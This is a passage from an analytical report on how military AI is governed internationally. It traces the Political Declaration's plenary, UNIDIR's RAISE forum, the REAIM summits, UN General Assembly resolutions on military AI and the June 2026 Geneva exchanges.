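By 13 November 2023 the Declaration had 45 endorsers, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore and South Korea (Wang, *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China*). It had 54, including the United States, when the State Department hosted the first plenary meeting on 19–20 March 2024. The meeting had 161 participants from 60 countries, some of which came only as observers (Akin Gump, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*, 2024).

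The plenary set up three working groups. The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, which covered testing and technical safeguards. Canada and Portugal led the group on accountability, which included training and documentation, and Austria led the group on oversight, which included legal reviews. In Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), the US official Mallory Stewart argued that the process let governments discuss practical problems privately, which would be harder at a summit full of companies and activists.

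The groups were to gather ideas for a second plenary in 2025, which does not appear to have taken place. Just Security reports that the process stopped when the US administration changed that year, and Horowitz and Kahn refer to its capacity-building work in the past tense. The commitments have no expiry date, so the endorsing governments can still keep them, and Canada or Austria could in principle reconvene the others. But without the Pentagon, the group would lack the member with the most experience to share. Much of the first plenary drew on American practice, including an online toolkit for checking military AI projects.

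### RAISE in Seoul and the industry framework

According to Afina and Persi Paoli, RAISE began with military AI because of diplomacy that included the preparations for the Seoul summit and the spread of the Declaration. The first roundtable and the Declaration's only known plenary took place in the same month. Six months later, RAISE's 2024 brief came out, and UNIDIR and Microsoft held a session in Seoul.

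The summit therefore helped to set RAISE's early agenda, but it is much harder to show that RAISE influenced the summit. The Blueprint covers several of the same themes, including data, trust and the life cycle of a system. However, the brief came out only days before governments endorsed the Blueprint, and Afina traces the text to the regional consultations that South Korea drew on as host. The Blueprint acknowledges the Declaration, the Geneva group and several other initiatives by name, but neither it nor the Pathways mentions RAISE.

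A stronger link dates from A Coruña, where UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched the Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain. It is to consist of voluntary principles and practical guidelines for companies, based on international law. According to UNIDIR's document of the same name, the framework should give companies a common standard of conduct and governments a clearer idea of what responsible procurement looks like. The decisions involved range from a system's design and training data to the supplier's support after delivery.

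UNIDIR says the framework will build on initiatives including RAISE, REAIM, the First Committee and the UN's principles on business and human rights. UNIDIR names three collaborators, Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation, and all three have staff on RAISE's public list of members. UNIDIR (2026) reported that representatives of all three also joined a closed-door meeting with other companies before the launch. This overlap suggests that RAISE gave UNIDIR a ready group of companies to work with. It does not prove this, because Microsoft was a donor before RAISE existed and other contributors have chosen to stay anonymous.

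The February launch only started the drafting. UNIDIR still calls the framework "proposed" and is looking for more collaborators. In late October, Khotcholava (2026) was still arguing for a shared framework in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, on the ground that companies make the important design choices long before an army deploys a system.

One worry is that companies are helping to write the standards for their own conduct. They can also contribute without endorsing the result, so Microsoft could help draft a guideline and then decline to follow it. However, the human rights office is also a partner in the framework and has no products to sell, and there is demand from outside the industry for guidance. Participants in the 2025 consultations wanted to know how companies were applying the principles and what they ought to be doing. The guidelines will probably have little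 effect unless defence ministries write them into contracts, which a voluntary framework cannot make them do.

UNIDIR also does a good deal of work for the summits outside RAISE. It advised the Dutch, South Korean and Spanish hosts, beginning well before 2023. It also designed and facilitated the 2025 consultations, and South Korea and Spain funded Afina's study. HCSS's *Responsible by Design* lists Persi Paoli as an expert to the Global Commission. UNIDIR's work for the summits and its work on RAISE are easy to confuse because the same people often appear in both. Afina, for instance, attended all five of the 2025 consultations, and she thanks Microsoft's Michael Karimian among those who supported or reviewed her report on them.

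### Does working outside the UN fragment the field?

In the 2025 consultations, a significant number of governments doubted that a forum outside the UN could last as a place for states to deliberate. Some governments did not know how REAIM's hosts chose whom to invite, whereas the UN has established rules of procedure. Some participants saw the summits as Western-led and suspected double standards. Governments with few diplomats and little money also said that they cannot take a full part in every process and would rather concentrate on the UN.

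Bruun and colleagues note that the Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI records a similar view, that initiatives outside the UN risk fragmentation and could undermine more inclusive efforts. In 2024, CIGI counted at least seven international initiatives on military AI.

The usual reply is that the UN process would have started later, or not at all, without these initiatives. UNIDIR's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications for International Peace* credits the summits and the Declaration with raising awareness and incubating policy, and describes the General Assembly's 2024 resolution as building on that momentum. As an adviser to the summits' hosts, UNIDIR has a stake in this view, but the sequence of events supports its account. The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two summits, sponsored the resolution soon after the Seoul summit.

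There is also some evidence that REAIM has had effects within countries. Many African governments began work on military AI strategies in 2024 and 2025, and participants in the Nairobi consultation said the previous year's round had helped prompt this. Others reported that the summits had informed their legal reviews of weapons. These accounts come from officials speaking at REAIM's own meetings, and some of the strategies would surely have appeared anyway as AI spread through armed forces.

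RSIS rejects the idea that the UN process drew support away from A Coruña, because the summits' founders sponsored the UN process. Their sponsorship shows that they intended the two to complement each other, but other governments may have reacted differently. An official with one travel budget may reasonably prefer the UN once it has taken up the subject, and some governments said they would prefer it.

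The reply is stronger as a defence of past summits than as a reason to hold more. Horowitz and Kahn see a reason to continue because they think the summits connect UN diplomats, who tend to discuss restrictions, with armed forces that are already buying AI and want to use it safely. They suggest that REAIM take over some of the practical training and advice that the Declaration used to provide. REAIM would need more defence officials to do this well, and many governments in the consultations felt that the defence sector had been left out.

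It is uncertain whether there will be a fourth summit. The Pathways refer to "upcoming REAIM hosts", but the A Coruña summit ended without any indication that another government would host in 2027. RSIS argues that any further summit should work on practical limits instead of another outcome document. That approach might suit the many governments that Afina found had returned to the consultations without endorsing the Blueprint.

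## The General Assembly process on military AI

The General Assembly first took up military AI in 2024, after several groups of states had discussed it outside the UN, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. The Netherlands and South Korea have sponsored a resolution on it every autumn since. The 2024 resolution led to a report by the Secretary-General, and the 2025 resolution led to a three-day meeting in Geneva. The 2026 resolution, which the First Committee approved in October, provides for a "structured dialogue".

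### Resolution 79/239

The draft of 16 October 2024 had 22 sponsors, including the United States, Britain, France, Brazil, Kenya and Singapore. In the First Committee, 165 states voted for it and 6 abstained. Only Russia and North Korea voted against, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The full Assembly adopted it on 24 December by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions.

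In resolution 79/239 the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to "matters governed by it" throughout the life cycle of military AI, which it divided into eleven stages from "pre-design" to decommissioning. This wording is close to a truism, and it leaves states free to disagree about whether, for example, a developer's choice of training data is such a matter.

The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI, with a focus on areas other than autonomous weapons, which the GGE already covered. It asked him to invite views from companies, scientists, civil society and the ICRC too. The Assembly encouraged UN bodies to hold exchanges on the subject with voluntary funding, which UNIDIR was already doing through RAISE. The resolution doesn't mention UNIDIR or RAISE, but it doesn't mention REAIM or the Political Declaration either, so the omission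 is weak evidence of what its drafters had read.

RAISE held its lunchtime meeting at UN headquarters on 24 October, eight days after the date on the draft, which was too late to affect the original text. The Dutch and Kenyan speakers came from governments that were already sponsoring the draft. The meeting may have helped other delegations understand the proposal before they voted, but with 165 supporters it would probably have passed anyway.

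### The Secretary-General's report

UN Secretary-General António Guterres published his report on military AI, A/80/78, in June 2025. Bruun and colleagues describe it as the first by a Secretary-General on the subject. It draws on 49 submissions, including 31 from member states, or about a sixth of the UN's membership.

Much of the report summarises the submissions, but the summary does not commit any government. Contributors saw possible benefits, such as better protection of civilians, and dangers, such as miscalculation and escalation. The report also covers how AI might be combined with cyber operations, biology, chemistry and nuclear weapons, and lists existing and proposed norms. Guterres himself called for a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI, which aligned him with the governments that wanted the UN to take over from smaller groups.

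UNIDIR wrote a briefing note on the subject for states. It also held its Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics under the RAISE name in March 2025, a few weeks before submissions were due. Diplomats still drafting submissions could have used what speakers said there. Showing that any did would require finding an idea in a government's submission that came from the conference and was not already widely discussed.

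UNIDIR and Microsoft also sent their own submissions, which let them put their views directly before every delegation. But the Assembly had told the Secretary-General to include outside contributions in an annex, so including these two does not show that governments agreed with them.

A month after the report came out, UNIDIR published a road map for future policy under the same title as the resolution. UNIDIR lists the Netherlands, South Korea and Microsoft among the funders of the programme that produced the road map. The Netherlands and South Korea were also leading the Assembly process, so they were helping to pay for research on where it should go next. That is a reason to look for other opinions on whether the process is working.

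### Resolution 80/58

In a United Nations transcript of 6 November 2025, the Dutch delegate acknowledged that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still developing national approaches. The new draft provided for three days of informal exchanges, where governments could discuss the Secretary-General's report without having to agree on anything. The Assembly adopted the draft on 1 December as resolution 80/58, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions.

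The United States voted against the resolution, together with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, although it had sponsored the 2024 text. Its delegation argued that the resolution "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" of global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States also argued, according to Just Security, that deciding the future of AI at the UN is a gross violation of national sovereignty, a more basic objection that different wording would not have met.

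The resolution won its large majority in good part because it required little. In the same round of voting, the Assembly also demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. Britain and France, which had sponsored the 2024 resolution on military AI, voted against the nuclear resolution. Disputes specific to nuclear weapons may explain part of the 49-vote difference, but it suggests that support for discussing military AI would shrink if a resolution set specific limits.

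### Three days in Geneva

The exchanges took place on 15–17 June 2026 and were open to all states, international organisations, the ICRC, academics, civil society and companies. The Assembly had asked UNODA to run the meeting and give the First Committee a written factual summary. The United States did not attend. In *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026) report that many governments from all regions actively participated, but Israel and most of the big technology companies in the military market did not.

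Delegates first discussed the meaning of basic terms, then the life cycle of military AI. Many worried that it would speed up decisions in combat, leaving less time for human judgement and making errors that kill civilians more likely. The responses they considered ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). Russia firmly opposed anything binding. Delegates broadly agreed that the talks should continue, but not on what they should produce.

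Joris works for ARTICLE 19, and Siatitsa and Falchetta for Privacy International, both human rights groups. They complain that delegates barely discussed privacy or the duties of companies, and treated military data as a neutral technical input even when it came from mass surveillance. They partly blame the choice of invited speakers, most of whom they describe as specialists in humanitarian law. The agenda in UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* gives this explanation little support. Only two of the 18 invited experts have legal job titles, and the rest include engineers, company staff and professors of international relations. UNODA had also listed human rights law and the private sector's role as discussion topics. The shortage of companies attending seems a better explanation, at least for the lack of discussion about their duties. However, the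 agenda gave existing and proposed norms only one hour out of 18.

Kenya announced at the meeting that it would host a fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027, according to Just Security. The next host had been undecided after the A Coruña summit. Kenya's offer means the summits will continue alongside the UN process.

UNIDIR arranged several events around the exchanges. On the last morning, it briefed diplomats on its new Centre of Excellence, finishing 15 minutes before the first session, and it launched the Centre the same day. The next Global Conference, again part of RAISE, followed on 18–19 June. Digital Watch's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* lists industry experts and military representatives among the planned participants. Diplomats who had come for the exchanges could therefore stay to meet some of the kinds of people who had been scarce in the official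 sessions.

### RAISE members among the speakers

RAISE had no formal role in the exchanges, but eight of the 18 expert speakers UNODA scheduled are on UNIDIR's public list of RAISE members. The experts were scheduled for sessions 2 to 8 and session 11. The other sessions had only officials as speakers, or no speakers at all.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University was scheduled to speak on terminology. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy and Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR were to speak on current trends, and Michael Karimian of Microsoft and the Pakistani researcher Anum Khan on design and testing. The three scheduled speakers on capacity-building included Jamal Mohamed Hassan of Kenya's defence ministry and Raúl Salgado Espinoza of FLACSO Ecuador. Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR was the only speaker scheduled for the session on norms.

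Eight out of 18 is 44 per cent. UNODA would probably have invited the two UNIDIR researchers even if RAISE did not exist. Excluding them leaves 6 out of 16, or 38 per cent, which is still a high share for a forum with 26 public members.

The most likely explanation is that UNODA needed a panel that governments from every region would accept, and UNIDIR had already assembled one for RAISE. The speakers from Chinese, Russian, Pakistani, Kenyan and Ecuadorian institutions were all RAISE members, while most of the other speakers worked in Europe, the United States or Australia. UNODA may have used UNIDIR's list or asked UNIDIR for names. It may also have found the same people independently, since few specialists work on military AI in some of these countries.

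The agenda lists no RAISE members as speakers in the three sessions on use in combat, on procurement and decommissioning, and on AI's combination with other technologies. RAISE's 2024 brief gives particular attention to procurement and decommissioning, so anyone using the agenda to promote the brief would presumably have wanted a member in that session. The agenda is also only a plan, so it does not show who attended or what they said. It identifies speakers by their employers and does not mention RAISE.

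According to Joris and colleagues, Persi Paoli spoke and argued that states should build on the rules they have already developed for civilian AI. He was the only invited expert on norms, which gave him an unusually good chance to influence the discussion. He attended as head of UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme, so any influence he had should be credited mainly to UNIDIR.

### Where the shared themes come from

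RAISE's six priority areas also overlap with the Assembly's first resolution and the June agenda.

| RAISE priority area | Resolution 79/239 | June 2026 agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base | Shared understanding and exchange of knowledge | Session on terms and where interpretations diverge |
| Trust | "Trustworthy" AI, but nothing on trust between states | Confidence-building measures in several sessions |
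| Human element | Human judgement and control over the use of force | Role of human operators |
| Data practices | Bias in datasets | Quality, representativeness and security of data |
| Life cycle management | Eleven stages, ending with decommissioning | Three sessions covering all eleven stages |
| Destabilization | Arms races, miscalculation, escalation, proliferation | Escalation, proliferation and misuse |

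The brief came out a few weeks before the draft resolution and could have influenced its wording, but the likeliest example, life cycle management, also appears in earlier UN texts. It seems the likeliest because both the brief and the draft include decommissioning, which discussions of military AI often leave out. However, the draft's eleven stages repeat, in the same order, a list in resolution 78/265 on civilian AI, which the Assembly adopted in March 2024, six months before the brief. The GGE's 2019 guiding principles had already called for considering human responsibility across a weapon's entire life cycle.

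Trust between states is a slightly better candidate, since it appears several times in the 2026 agenda but not in the 2024 resolution. However, confidence-building measures are a standard tool of arms control, and according to the agenda, governments had raised them in various forums.

The brief's more distinctive proposals would be better evidence, but two of them, the "living" lexicon and the global network of scientists, are not on the agenda. The session on terminology comes closest, because UNODA wanted it to identify where technical, military, legal and policy specialists use words differently, and the lexicon would record such differences between states. But UNODA also asked how to promote convergence on terms, whereas Afina and Persi Paoli had concluded that universal definitions were not achievable.

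### A structured dialogue

On 30 October 2026 the First Committee approved the third resolution with 171 votes in favour, six more than the first had received there. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). The full Assembly was considering international security texts by early December, when CGTN's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026) reported that it had adopted a Chinese resolution on peaceful uses. The Assembly adopted both earlier resolutions on military AI, and the committee vote leaves little doubt about its support for the third.

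The phrase seems to mean something more regular than the June exchanges but less ambitious than what many governments wanted there. According to Just Security, most states in Geneva wanted a new UN process, and many favored an open-ended working group. The Assembly can create such a group by majority vote, and every UN member can join. Several governments wanted the group to focus on a few subjects, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems.

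One reason for caution about a new working group was that the First Committee had to vote before the CCW's Review Conference decided the future of the GGE. The new group might have duplicated the GGE's talks on autonomous weapons or drawn attention away from them. Three weeks after the committee's vote, CCW members agreed to continue those talks until 2028, according to an Associated Press report in Arab News. A working group could now leave autonomous weapons to the GGE and cover the rest of military AI. It would still be hard to decide which group should cover software that recommends targets to a partly autonomous weapon. Small delegations would also have to attend a new working group's meetings on top of those of recent UN working groups on cyber security, outer space and biological weapons.

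Russia proposed the UN Disarmament Commission instead. All UN members belong to it, and it makes recommendations by consensus. Earlier in 2026 the United States had opposed putting emerging technologies on the Commission's agenda, and because of the dispute the Commission could meet only informally. Russia could therefore present itself as open to discussion while suggesting a forum that the United States was likely to block. Just Security suggests the proposal may have been mischievous. Unlike Russia and the United States, China supported a new UN process.

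Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might make a working group more acceptable to Russia and the United States, because either could then block a result it disliked. Russia has asked for consensus, so the concession might persuade it. The concession looks less useful with the present US administration, which already had a veto in the Disarmament Commission and still did not want the subject on the Commission's agenda. The United States does take part in the GGE, which also works by consensus, so a later administration might accept a working group on the same terms. But the sponsors would give up majority voting, the main advantage of the General Assembly.

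UNIDIR has been setting up its own permanent forum. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, gave the launch date as 22 October, during the First Committee's session. The article calls the new body the first international forum for the key players on military AI, although RAISE was already two and a half years old. Robin Geiss, UNIDIR's director, was vague about what the forum would do, but said that all five major nuclear powers had funded the Centre it belongs to. If so, the United States has funded UNIDIR's work on military AI while refusing to attend the UN's meeting on the subject, and UNIDIR may be able to reach American officials when a working group could not. The forum is only consultative, so governments would still need the Assembly or another body of states to adopt anything.
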